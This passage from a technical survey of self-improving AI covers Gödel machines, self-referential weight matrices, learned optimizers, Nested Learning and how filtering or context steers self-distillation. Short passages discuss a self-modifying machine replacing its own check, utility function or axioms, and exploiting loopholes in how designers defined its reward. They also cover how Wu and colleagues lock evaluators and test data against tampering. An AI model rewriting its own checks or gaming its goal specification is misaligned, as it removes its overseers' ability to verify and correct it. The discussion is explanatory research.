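The hardware axioms let the searcher prove how long each version takes, and the initial state axioms supply the old code for comparison with the new. The searcher must also prove that switching has higher utility than waiting, though it doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. Because both versions return the same results, the faster searcher goes through the same proofs in the same order as the old one, and after the first 40 calls it reaches every later rewrite sooner. The main risk is that the old searcher was about to find something valuable, which installing the new version would delay by up to 20,000 cycles. The proof must show that the time saved outweighs this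 risk.

A limited rewrite can also change how the machine acts in the world. Schmidhuber imagines a machine controlling an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The machine has no time to prove which route to the supermarket is best, but it may quickly prove that it should make one simple change to its evening plan and set off, leaving the route details for later.

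### What the machine can and cannot rewrite

Schmidhuber writes that the Gödel machine has no unchangeable software. His paper supports the following list:

| Part | Can the machine change it? |
|---|---|
| Problem solver | Yes. For example, it could start to run experiments that reveal more about the environment. |
| Division of time between solver and searcher | Yes. This is among the simplest rewrites. |
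| Proof searcher | Yes. The machine could speed it up, change the order in which it tries proofs, or delete it. |
| *Check* and the target theorem | Yes, through a rewrite that the existing *check* has approved. |
| Axioms | Yes. It could replace them or add to them with theorems that follow from them. |
| Utility function | Yes, if the new one is provably better according to the old one. |
| Physical hardware | Yes, by building more of it in the outside world. |
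| Clock and input storage | No. The hardware reserves these parts of memory. |
| Rule by which the existing hardware executes instructions | No. Schmidhuber calls it hardwired. |

*Switchprog* can overwrite both the axioms and the utility function, so neither is a fixed part of the machine. But the first rewrite always depends on the original versions of both. Suppose the machine replaces its utility function with a formula that ranks every option the same way but is quicker to calculate. It must first use the old function to evaluate all the consequences for the rest of its life, including later rewrites that it will approve using the new function. The designers' goal can therefore continue to govern the machine after the code that defined it has been overwritten.

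*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts its own scheme for self-improving programs to match the Gödel machine, and claims that the two are equivalent. But its version allows less rewriting than Schmidhuber's original machine, because it supplies the axioms and the utility function from outside as read-only data.

A Gödel machine can also change its hardware by acting on its surroundings, although a rewrite can't alter how its present processor works. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it would earn more reward by spending the first ten years building faster computers.

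Protecting the input storage also prevents the machine from writing a high reward there, since rewards in Schmidhuber's examples depend on inputs that only the environment can supply. The machine could still look for actions that cause the environment to send the right input. Those actions may be what the designers want, or they may exploit a loophole in how the designers defined the goal.

A Gödel machine can also remove its own ability to self-modify. If the most rewarding behavior is to repeat one simple action forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. It would then be a fixed program, even though it had complete control over its software before the deletion. In a short history of AI, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that the optimality result covers even rewrites that destroy the searcher.

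### Improvements the machine cannot prove

The requirement of proof also excludes many good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must ignore an improvement if the claim that it is useful is one of those statements, even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber accepts that someone could construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

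Rice's theorem, a related result, seems more damaging because it implies that no general procedure can decide nontrivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. This might leave only trivial improvements within reach. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite ranges of inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events. This answers the objection in principle, but a finite problem can still be too large to solve.

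Time is the more practical limit. Schmidhuber describes the initial searcher as having an optimal order of complexity. If some proof technique $w$ would find the proof in $f$ steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of $f/P(w)$ steps. The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. Suppose the language for proof techniques has only two instructions and the right technique is 40 instructions long. Then $P(w)$ is $2^{-40}$, and the factor is about a trillion. A Gödel machine could later rewrite its searcher to reduce this delay, but the slow initial searcher would have to find the first such rewrite.

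Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry us, since humans can't do much either when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. His argument is less convincing for machine learning, where people routinely adopt improvements without proof. Zweiger and colleagues, for example, judged SEAL's outer loop by its test scores rather than by proving its benefit from axioms about the model.

Yet a Gödel machine could use test results too. Its axioms include probability theory, and it can record observations as facts, so in principle it could prove that a change has a higher expected utility given the tests so far. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also says that formal reasoning is compatible with an uncertain environment, but that the necessary model and proof are difficult to obtain for a complex learning system.

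In SEAL's inner update, for example, the hardware axioms would be enough, at least in principle, to work out how fine-tuning changes each of the model's weights. But a proof that the update is worth keeping would also need assumptions about which questions users will ask later, how much each correct answer is worth, and what other updates the model might write if it waited. People would have to state these assumptions formally before the proof search began.

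### Attempts to build one

In 2003, Schmidhuber wrote that researchers should build Gödel machines, and that they would first need to find convenient hardware, a formal language closer to how mathematicians write, suitable instructions for proof techniques, and helpful theorems about the searcher to include from the start. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, which describes the design a few years later, reports that no practical implementation existed yet.

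The best-documented attempt comes from Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him during the work, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is currently doing. He planned to run the problem solver and the proof searcher as parallel processes, with a scheduler dividing time between them. The searcher would also be able to rewrite the scheduler.

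Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and allows interruptions between them, which gives an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect or change itself. He had not finished the part that justifies a change. He was still encoding a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, so that a program running on Sleight could reason about it. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contains the prover. He named Löb's theorem, which restricts what a proof system can prove about its own reliability, as another possible obstacle. Muehlhauser's interview does not mention the system ever proving that a rewrite would be useful and then carrying it out.

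Sleight also illustrates why something beneath the rewritable software must stay fixed. Some older designs were conceived as an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below it, so that a program could always move up a level and redefine how its instructions work. Steunebrink objected that the instructions' meaning would then be circular or have no foundation. He instead used a single interpreter, whose internal records programs can change without being able to crash it. A Gödel machine needs this stability because its hardware axioms are useful only while they correctly describe what the instructions do.

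Later projects have often kept the name and dropped the proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, tests its rewrites instead. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate. Their system freezes a candidate and compares it with the current version on fresh test examples. Before it sees the results, it sets aside a small allowance for error, such as

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

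for the $k$-th attempt. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8% and the third about 0.4%. However many attempts follow, these allowances never add up to more than 5%. Provided that each test is valid, the chance that the system ever accepts a change that is no improvement is therefore at most 5%.

Loose testing can often let useless or harmful changes through. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a numerical task in which they knew the true value of every change. A rule that used only eight test comparisons per proposal accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs at one accuracy setting. Strict testing needs many more examples. By their formula for one simple test, about 203,000 fresh examples are enough to give an 80% chance of confirming a one-point improvement on the first attempt, and about 327,000 on the tenth. Other tests may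 need fewer. In a short demonstration with an image classifier, the system accepted one new version, continued training from it and rejected the next.

A certificate in Wu and colleagues' system shows only that the new version probably scores better on a chosen test. It doesn't compare the change with everything the system might find later, so Wu and colleagues give up global optimality. They also prevent candidate versions from changing the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that issues certificates, or the record of error allowances. A Gödel machine could replace its own check after proving that the replacement was worthwhile. In Wu and colleagues' system, a certificate earned under the old test isn't enough to justify a new test, so any change to the test needs a separate justification.

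## Did self-referential neural networks do without a fixed learning rule?

Schmidhuber was working on self-improving systems 16 years before the Gödel machine, and his earlier designs required no proofs. One was the self-referential neural network, which controls all of its own variables and can therefore change its weights while it runs. Such a network still needs starting weights, which researchers have usually found with ordinary gradient descent. Those who tried to do without a human-designed optimizer kept a fixed rule for selecting the best-performing versions.

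### The early designs

The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that no small set of algorithms could capture the essence of learning, so a system should also learn how to learn. It should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. To go beyond one such level, he proposed applying the strategies to themselves. The system would need a description of itself that let it inspect and change all its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure to favor useful changes. He built a small self-referential programming language to illustrate this, but conceded that his results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were too weak.

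Schmidhuber described a neural network of this kind in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993). Each connection has a binary address, which for a network with 1,000 connections takes ten bits. Ten of the network's units point to a weight that the network wants to read, and a special input unit receives its value. Another ten point to a weight that it wants to change, and one more unit, $\Delta$, sets the size of the change:

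$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - \mathrm{mod}(t)\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}(t)$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ at time $t$, $\mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})$ is its address, and $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ is the address the network is pointing to. The function $g$ is 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 when they don't. The units that set $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ have weights too, so the network can also change how it changes itself. Additional input units supply the size of its recent errors.

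The starting weights, $w_{ab}(1)$, come from a different rule. After each training sequence, the training program adjusts them by gradient descent:

$$w_{ab}(1) \leftarrow w_{ab}(1) - \eta\, \frac{\partial E^{total}}{\partial w_{ab}(1)},$$

where $E^{total}$ is the network's total error over the sequence and $\eta$ is a constant learning rate. This fixed rule searches for starting weights from which the network's own changes lead to few errors.

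The search takes a lot of computation. In a network with $n$ connections, each time step takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ operations, or about 10 million when $n$ is 1,000. Schmidhuber also warned that gradient descent could get stuck in the many local minima of the error. He called the paper a thought experiment, and it reports no trained network.

### A matrix that writes its own training examples

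*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) made the idea practical. It builds on *fast weight programmers*, a design from the early 1990s in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another. The writing network's weights stay fixed after training. Adding a third network to rewrite the writer, and a fourth to rewrite the third, would still leave the top network with fixed weights. Irie and colleagues instead merged all the levels into a single matrix that rewrites itself.

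At each step $t$, the matrix performs four calculations:

$$y_t,\, k_t,\, q_t,\, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\psi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\psi(k_t)$$

$$v_t = W_{t-1}\,\psi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\otimes\psi(k_t)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $W_{t-1}$ and $W_t$ are the weight matrix before and after the step.
- $x_t$ is the input, and $y_t$ is the output that goes on to the rest of the network.
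- $k_t$, the key, is the pattern for which the matrix will change its response.
- $\bar v_t$ is the matrix's current response to the key.
- $q_t$, the query, is a second pattern, and the response to it, $v_t$, becomes the new target for the key.
- $\beta_t$ sets the learning rate, after the function $\sigma$ has squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\psi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.
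- $\otimes$ is the outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another to fill a whole matrix.

In practice, Irie and colleagues use four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix that produces $y$, $k$, $q$ or $\beta$.

To see what the update achieves, we can apply the new matrix to the same key:

$$W_t\,\psi(k_t) = \bar v_t + \sigma(\beta_t)\,\lVert\psi(k_t)\rVert^2\,(v_t - \bar v_t).$$

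If one entry of $\psi(k_t)$ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, then $\lVert\psi(k_t)\rVert^2$ is also close to 1. A learning rate of 0.5 would then move the response about halfway from the old value to the target.

This is also exactly one step of gradient descent. Take $\psi(k_t)$ as a training input, $v_t$ as the right answer, and half the squared error as the loss:

$$L(W) = \tfrac12 \lVert v_t - W\psi(k_t)\rVert^2.$$

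At $W_{t-1}$, the gradient is $-(v_t-\bar v_t)\otimes\psi(k_t)$, and a step of size $\sigma(\beta_t)$ against it gives the formula for $W_t$. The matrix therefore produces its own training example and sets a learning rate, but the update follows a fixed formula, the delta rule. SEAL's model also generates training text in one experiment and sets a learning rate in the other. In this respect, a network designed to be fully self-referential is surprisingly close to a model that generates its own training data.

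The matrix differs from SEAL in two important ways, though. After each change, it immediately writes the next training example, so its changes build on one another, whereas SEAL discards its inner updates during the outer loop. SEAL's outer loop also doesn't account for how a change in the weights would affect the model's ability to learn from a given self-edit. Irie and colleagues' training program follows the gradient through the self-modifications themselves, over stretches of 50 steps in their game experiments, so it directly trains the matrix to learn well from its own examples.

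The delta rule also limits what a single step can change. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ have 128 entries each and there is one learning rate, $W$ contains 49,280 weights, but the update depends only on a list of 385 numbers, a list of 128, and the learning rate. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that some reuse of this kind is unavoidable. A layer with $N$ activations has $N^2$ weights, so a network that updates all of its variables has to reuse some numbers.

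The starting matrix $W_0$ comes from ordinary gradient descent. In the game experiments, the network returns to $W_0$ at the start of every episode, so its self-modifications last at most one episode. The image-processing layers in front of the matrix do not modify themselves.

### What self-modification added in the experiments

Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on few-shot learning, in which a network is given a few labeled images from each of five classes and must then classify a new image. They used Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs. In a harder version, the images switched from one set to the other partway through. They also trained a single agent on six video games and tested it on new levels.

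The most informative comparison is with DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer that uses the same update rule but has a fixed writing network.

| Test | DeltaNet (fixed writer) | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class (% correct) | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class (% correct) | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class (% correct) | 62.7 | 61.4 |
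| Switching test, Omniglot part (% correct) | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Switching test, Mini-ImageNet part (% correct) | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Six games, new levels (normalized score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

In the games, the same agent without self-modification scored only 15.3, so changing weights during play clearly helped. The changes also needed time to accumulate, since resetting them every 50 steps instead of at the end of an episode lowered the score to 16.1. But most of the improvement did not require the writer to rewrite itself. DeltaNet, which has a fixed writer, reached 18.6. The self-referential network scored 1.4 points higher, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Self-reference helped most clearly after the switch to Mini-ImageNet, when the network had to adapt to a new kind of image.

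Irie and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the self-modifications will, in the long run, keep serving the objective for which gradient descent trained $W_0$. A Gödel machine must justify each rewrite by its existing utility function, but the matrix updates itself at every step without such a check.

### Why a network with memory can do the same

Self-referential networks might still be worth having if they could compute something that other networks can't. But Kirsch and Schmidhuber's equivalence proof rules this out, since a large enough network with memory can give the same outputs. They write the two kinds of network as

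$$\phi,\, y \leftarrow g_\phi(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h,\, y \leftarrow f_\theta(h, x).$$

Here $g$ is the self-referential network, while $f$ has fixed weights $\theta$ and changes only its memory $h$. The proof constructs an $f$ that imitates $g$:

1. Put the starting variables of $g$ into the memory of $f$, so that $h_0 = \phi_0$.
2. Choose $\theta$ so that $f$ reads $\phi$ from its memory, calculates the output and the new variables just as $g$ would, and writes the new variables back.
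3. If the memory holds the right variables before a step, then both networks give the same output, and the memory also holds the right variables after the step. Since this is true at the start, it remains true for every sequence of inputs.

Suppose that $g$ has a single variable, the weight $\phi = 1$. It outputs $\phi x$ and then adds a tenth of its output to $\phi$, so if it receives the input 2 twice, it outputs 2 and then 2.4. A second network stores a value $h$ in memory, starting at 1, and follows the fixed instruction "output $hx$, then add a tenth of the output to $h$". It gives the same outputs without changing any weight.

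The reverse is simpler. A network with memory is a self-referential network that replaces some of its variables with identical copies.

The proof does not show that $f$ would be small or easy to train, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that one design may be easier to optimize than the other. But if a human-designed optimizer has to find the starting values in both cases ($\phi_0$ for one network, $\theta$ and $h_0$ for the other), self-changing weights add no expressive power.

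The two designs differ once we remove the optimizer. A network with fixed weights then has no way to obtain useful ones, whereas a self-referential network could start from random weights and replace all of them. (Kirsch and Schmidhuber noted that random fixed weights might be enough if they allow sufficient self-modification through memory, but did not explore this.) Self-reference is therefore most useful when no outside optimizer sets the weights, and some researchers have tried to build self-referential systems without one.

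### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that improves without gradient descent and uses a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. The table gives the probability of each instruction at each place in a short program, and the learner acts by drawing instructions from it. Most instructions do arithmetic or move numbers around. One instruction, IncProb, raises a probability in the table by 15%, which can make IncProb itself more or less likely to run later. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* calls such a table a self-modifying policy, because the learning algorithm is part of the policy that it changes.

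Random self-modifications would soon ruin the learner, so a separate procedure, the success-story algorithm, undoes those that don't pay. Before every change, it saves the old probabilities. From time to time, it checks whether the learner has earned reward faster since its latest surviving changes than since the ones before them. If not, it restores the old probabilities and checks the next most recent changes in the same way. The surviving changes, which began at times $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_V$, then satisfy

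$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V},$$

where $R(t)$ is the total reward up to the present time $t$.

Suppose the learner changed itself at steps 100 and 200, when its total reward was 10 and 30, and its total at step 300 is 40. It has earned 0.10 per step since step 200, but 0.15 per step since step 100. The algorithm therefore undoes the second change. It keeps the first, because 0.15 is more than the lifetime average of 0.13.

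Since the comparison includes all later reward, a change can survive by making later changes more useful. But the evidence for each change is a single stretch of experience, so a useless change may survive by luck. The algorithm can still undo it at a later check.

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the learner a series of increasingly difficult functions to compute, from $x+y$ to $(x+y-z)^8$. It mastered the last one after about 100 million trials, while they estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$. The comparison favors the learner, because it could practice on easier functions first. By the end, it had modified itself about 500,000 times, but only about 200 of those modifications were still in force. Its use of IncProb rose sharply soon after the start and fell near the end, when it had little left to learn. The researchers found it hard to tell how much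 the learner had used self-modification to get better at self-modification.

Another experiment gives better evidence for the undo rule. A program searched for routes through a maze and updated its probabilities with a fixed formula. With the best learning rate for each version, the program needed 1.82 million steps without the success-story algorithm and 873,000 with it.

The learner could not change the success-story algorithm, the rewards, or the 15% by which IncProb raises a probability. But it could in principle postpone its next evaluation with an instruction called EndSelfMod, which ends a series of self-modifications and can set how many rewards must arrive before that evaluation. In the function experiment, the researchers fixed this number at five.

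### Selecting among self-modifying networks

Kirsch and Schmidhuber use selection with a neural network. Their method, *fitness monotonic execution*, starts with a self-referential network whose weights are random. The network changes itself by an outer-product rule much like the one above. A program repeats three steps:

1. Choose a stored version of the network, giving preference to those with a higher average reward.
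2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it changes its own weights.
3. Store the changed version.

The success-story algorithm keeps one history of changes, whereas this program keeps many versions and can return to any of them. No optimizer proposes new weights. The versions differ because the networks choose their actions partly at random and the environment may also be unpredictable.

The researchers first tried the method on a two-armed bandit, a game with one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, they had a network that always chose the rewarding lever. But simple hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, worked equally well.

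In Cartpole, where a network must balance a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to keep the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber infer that the program had selected better ways of both self-modifying and balancing. This is plausible, but they ran only five repetitions on a simple task. The outer-product changes may also have suited the task better than random noise from the beginning, in which case the networks could have improved faster without getting better at changing themselves.

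In a third test, the good and bad levers swapped at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch levers after a swap. Networks without this input failed to adapt, so the successful ones had learned to respond to feedback during their run.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether fitness monotonic execution is itself a minimal meta-optimizer. An optimizer usually specifies how to change a solution, but here the network generates the changes. A fixed rule still determines which versions get more computing time, and no network can alter it. The architecture was also hard-coded, although the researchers suggest that networks could one day add or remove their own neurons. The network controlled only how to search for better solutions, because the system's designers fixed what counts as success.

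### Optimizers that train each other

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tried to replace the human-designed optimizer. A *learned optimizer* is a neural network that turns gradients into weight changes, which is usually done by a hand-written rule such as Adam. Researchers normally use Adam to train the learned optimizer itself, but Metz and colleagues started with ten randomly initialized learned optimizers and had them train each other.

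The system has three levels. At the lowest level, a learned optimizer trains ordinary networks on tasks such as image classification. At the middle level, learned optimizers adjust the weights of learned optimizers to make them better at this training. At the top level, a program compares two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks about every three hours. It keeps the weights of the better one and the optimizer that was training it, and sometimes assigns a different trainer at random.

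At first the optimizers learned slowly or failed completely, since the optimizers training them were random too. After several days, they matched a version of Adam that used one learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, because better optimizers were also better at training, and eventually beat Adam even with its learning rate tuned separately for each task. The run lasted ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores. Metz and colleagues measured these results on the kinds of task the optimizers had trained on, so they don't show how well the optimizers would handle unfamiliar ones.

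Unlike SEAL, this system changes the optimizer. But the researchers still chose the tasks, the loss that produces the gradients, the optimizers' architecture and the selection procedure, so the positive feedback, though real, took place inside a fixed program.

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, let an update rule supply its own target but kept the outer optimizer. Their program applies the rule for $K$ steps, continues for some further steps, and uses the result as a target $\tilde{x}$. It then adjusts the rule's parameters, $w$, so that $K$ steps would bring the learner closer to the target:

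$$\tilde{w} = w - \beta\,\nabla_w\, \mu\big(\tilde{x},\, x^{(K)}(w)\big).$$

Here $x^{(K)}(w)$ is the learner's parameters after $K$ steps, $\mu$ measures their distance from the target, and $\beta$ is a step size. The rule learns from its own future results, but an ordinary gradient step updates it.

### What trains the newer architectures?

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, traces a line from the 1993 matrix to recent networks that learn algorithms for continual learning. The most ambitious of the newer designs comes mainly from Google. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own data, objective and update frequency.

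By their account, today's language models use only the two extremes of update frequency. The attention mechanism, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, responds to every new token, while most other weights never change after training. Their *continuum memory system* adds blocks of weights that update at intermediate intervals, for example one after every 16 tokens and another after every 4,096. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it.

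Behrouz and colleagues combine this memory with a self-modifying module in an architecture called Hope. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the module to images, describes five linked memories that store content, produce keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the model retains. As the model reads, its stored content and the way it learns can therefore change together.

Even so, an ordinary optimizer trains the outermost level. In Nested Learning, this slowest level is pre-training, which uses a fixed dataset, an objective such as predicting the next token, and an optimizer such as AdamW. In one version of the memory system, each slower level also learns the starting state of the next faster level, and the faster level resets to that state when its context ends. The 1993 and 2022 networks used the same arrangement with fewer levels.

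Self-modification can also require new restrictions. In *VisionHOPE*, the unconstrained self-modifying update was unstable on images, so the researchers added a scheme to control the size of each step. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) describes a related problem with Chang and Lipson's older design, in which a network predicts its own weights. After several generations of imperfect copying, the networks could no longer do their other tasks.

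The system in *AutoHebb* (2026) is not fully self-referential. Its main network produces the output, while a control network receives feedback and sets how strongly certain weights change. The other weights stay fixed while the system runs. By Kirsch and Schmidhuber's reasoning, something other than the system's own updates must supply those fixed weights.

Behrouz and colleagues might object to drawing a line between the network and its optimizer at all. They argue that there is no clear boundary between training a model and running it, and that an optimizer is itself a kind of memory. For example, gradient descent with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients,

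$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,\nabla_W L(W_t; x_{t+1}), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - m_{t+1},$$

so $m$ stores information about earlier data much as a network's memory does. This is a useful way to compare the two, and it has led the researchers to new optimizers. But a model doesn't gain control of its optimizer because we describe both in the same terms. During pre-training, the contents of $m$ change at every step, while the formula that updates them stays as the developers wrote it.

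## How far can the choice of training text steer a model's weights?

Even when the update formula is fixed, the result depends on the text that goes into it. A model can steer its own weights by writing training text, as the bridge example suggests, but only if that text differs from its ordinary output. If the model trains on whatever it would have written anyway, the updates don't push its weights in any particular direction on average. In SEAL, the difference comes from a passage the model reads and a filter that picks the best self-edits.

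### Training on unfiltered output

Suppose that a model writes a text $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y)$ and then trains on it by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary next-token training. Each text pushes the weights in the direction that makes that text more likely, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$. Averaged over everything the model might write, the push is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

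The first step works because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the two factors of $p$ cancel. The last step works because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

Take a model with only two possible outputs, A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2. A single number $z$, the logit, sets these probabilities through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on A pushes $z$ up by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ (times the learning rate), and training on B pushes it down by 0.8. B is four times rarer but pushes four times as hard, so the average is

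$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0.$$

More generally, if a share $q$ of the training examples are A and the model gives A a probability of $p$, the average push on $z$ is

$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p.$$

The model moves toward the proportions in its training data. If it wrote the data itself, without help or selection, it is already there.

The change is zero only on average. Ten samples might contain nine As and one B, which would push $z$ up by 0.1, or seven As and three Bs, which would push it down by 0.1. These changes are due to chance and contain no information about which output is better.

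### What a filter contributes

Suppose a program checks the outputs and keeps only A. Then $q$ is 1 and the push is 0.2, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of A from 80% to about 83%. If the program kept only B, a step at the same learning rate would lower it to about 64%. The model wrote the same texts in both cases, so the filter alone determined the direction of the change.

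SEAL's outer loop and several older methods work this way. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes methods that fine-tune a model on whichever of its own outputs pass a check, including ReST-EM, which SEAL uses. It also notes that when researchers draw samples and keep the correct ones, the number of training examples for each problem rises with the model's success rate on that problem. In the two-output case, if A is the right answer, we can calculate that the average push per sample drawn is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.16 when it succeeds 80% of the time, and about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The push is zero if the model never succeeds, because no samples pass the filter.

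The model can also do the filtering. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes several candidate solutions, verifies them, and trains on those that pass. This doesn't contradict the zero result, because judging a finished solution is a different and often easier task than writing one. But Zweiger and colleagues warn that the model's current ability to evaluate limits all such methods, and they consider learning from external data more promising.

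*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case for the derivation. Researchers at Apple had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without testing whether any were correct. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. All six models improved, and one with 30 billion weights rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

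However, the researchers sampled the solutions at a different *temperature*, a number that divides $z$ before the model draws an output. A model that normally writes A 80% of the time would write it 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% of the time at a temperature of 2. They also truncated the distribution, which prevents the model from drawing unlikely tokens at all. Either change makes $q$ differ from $p$.

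The Apple researchers think truncation helps because code mixes two kinds of position. After "if n ==", usually only one continuation is right, though many wrong ones keep a little probability. At the start of a function, several continuations may lead to good solutions. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes errors at the first kind of position and leaves several options at the second. At every temperature the researchers tried, the original 30-billion-weight model scored at least 11 points below the trained version. So training on its own unchecked text did improve the model, but the researchers' sampling settings steered that training.

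### What a passage contributes

A passage changes what the model writes in the first place. Suppose the model reads a passage $c$, writes a text with probability $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, and then trains on that text without the passage. The average push is now

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_c \,\big\|\, p_\theta\big).$$

Here $p_c$ is the distribution of texts the model writes with the passage in its context. We hold this distribution fixed during training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. Training therefore moves the model toward what it would write if the passage were still in its context.

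Suppose the model answers "1987" 10% of the time when asked when the bridge closed to cars, but 90% of the time after reading the passage. Without any filter, the average push on the logit for "1987" is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines *context distillation* as a form of self-distillation that puts the behavior a prompt induces into the model's weights. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that one early line of work used it to instill a fixed context, such as a persona or written principles. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses a variant in which the learner writes its answers without the context. A teacher that can see the context then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answers, and training brings the learner's and teacher's probabilities closer together.

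The result does not always match the formula exactly. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a trained model its old context back lowered its accuracy in most of the settings tested. Sometimes the model got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the context. If training had simply reproduced the effect of the context, one would expect restoring the context to be harmless.

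SEAL's inner update trains the model to write implications of a passage, but the model is then tested on questions written by other people. The derivation doesn't guarantee that making the model more likely to write "the bridge carried cars for 56 years" also makes it more likely to answer a question about the closing date correctly. The form of the text clearly matters, since training on the passage alone barely helped, even though it contained every fact needed to answer the questions.

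In SEAL's passage experiment, the passage supplies facts that the model lacked, and the filter selects among the ways of writing them down. The model generates the candidate texts and connects the passage to things it had already learned, such as how to subtract 1931 from 1987. But without the passage or the filter, training on those texts would not move the weights in any particular direction on average.

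### A QR code in the weights

SEAL gives one reward to a whole self-edit. Scoring each piece of training text separately allows much finer control. Thrush, Park and colleagues demonstrated this in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) by using paraphrases of Wikipedia articles to draw a QR code in a model's weights.

In their experiment, the *generator*, a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion weights, wrote the paraphrases. The *target*, OpenAI's older GPT-2 model, trained on them by ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers then examined a 21-by-21 square of weights in GPT-2's output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Coloring each weight according to whether training had raised or lowered it produced a scannable QR code.

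The simplest way to train such a generator would be to have it write a dataset, train the target on it, and give the whole dataset one reward. But each round used 98,304 paraphrases, and a single score would reveal almost nothing about which of them had helped. Thrush and colleagues' method, the *Dataset Policy Gradient*, gives each example its own reward. The training program attaches a weight $w_i$ to the loss on example $i$, sets all these weights to 1, and calculates

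$$r_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\, \Phi\big(\mathcal{A}(w, D)\big)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

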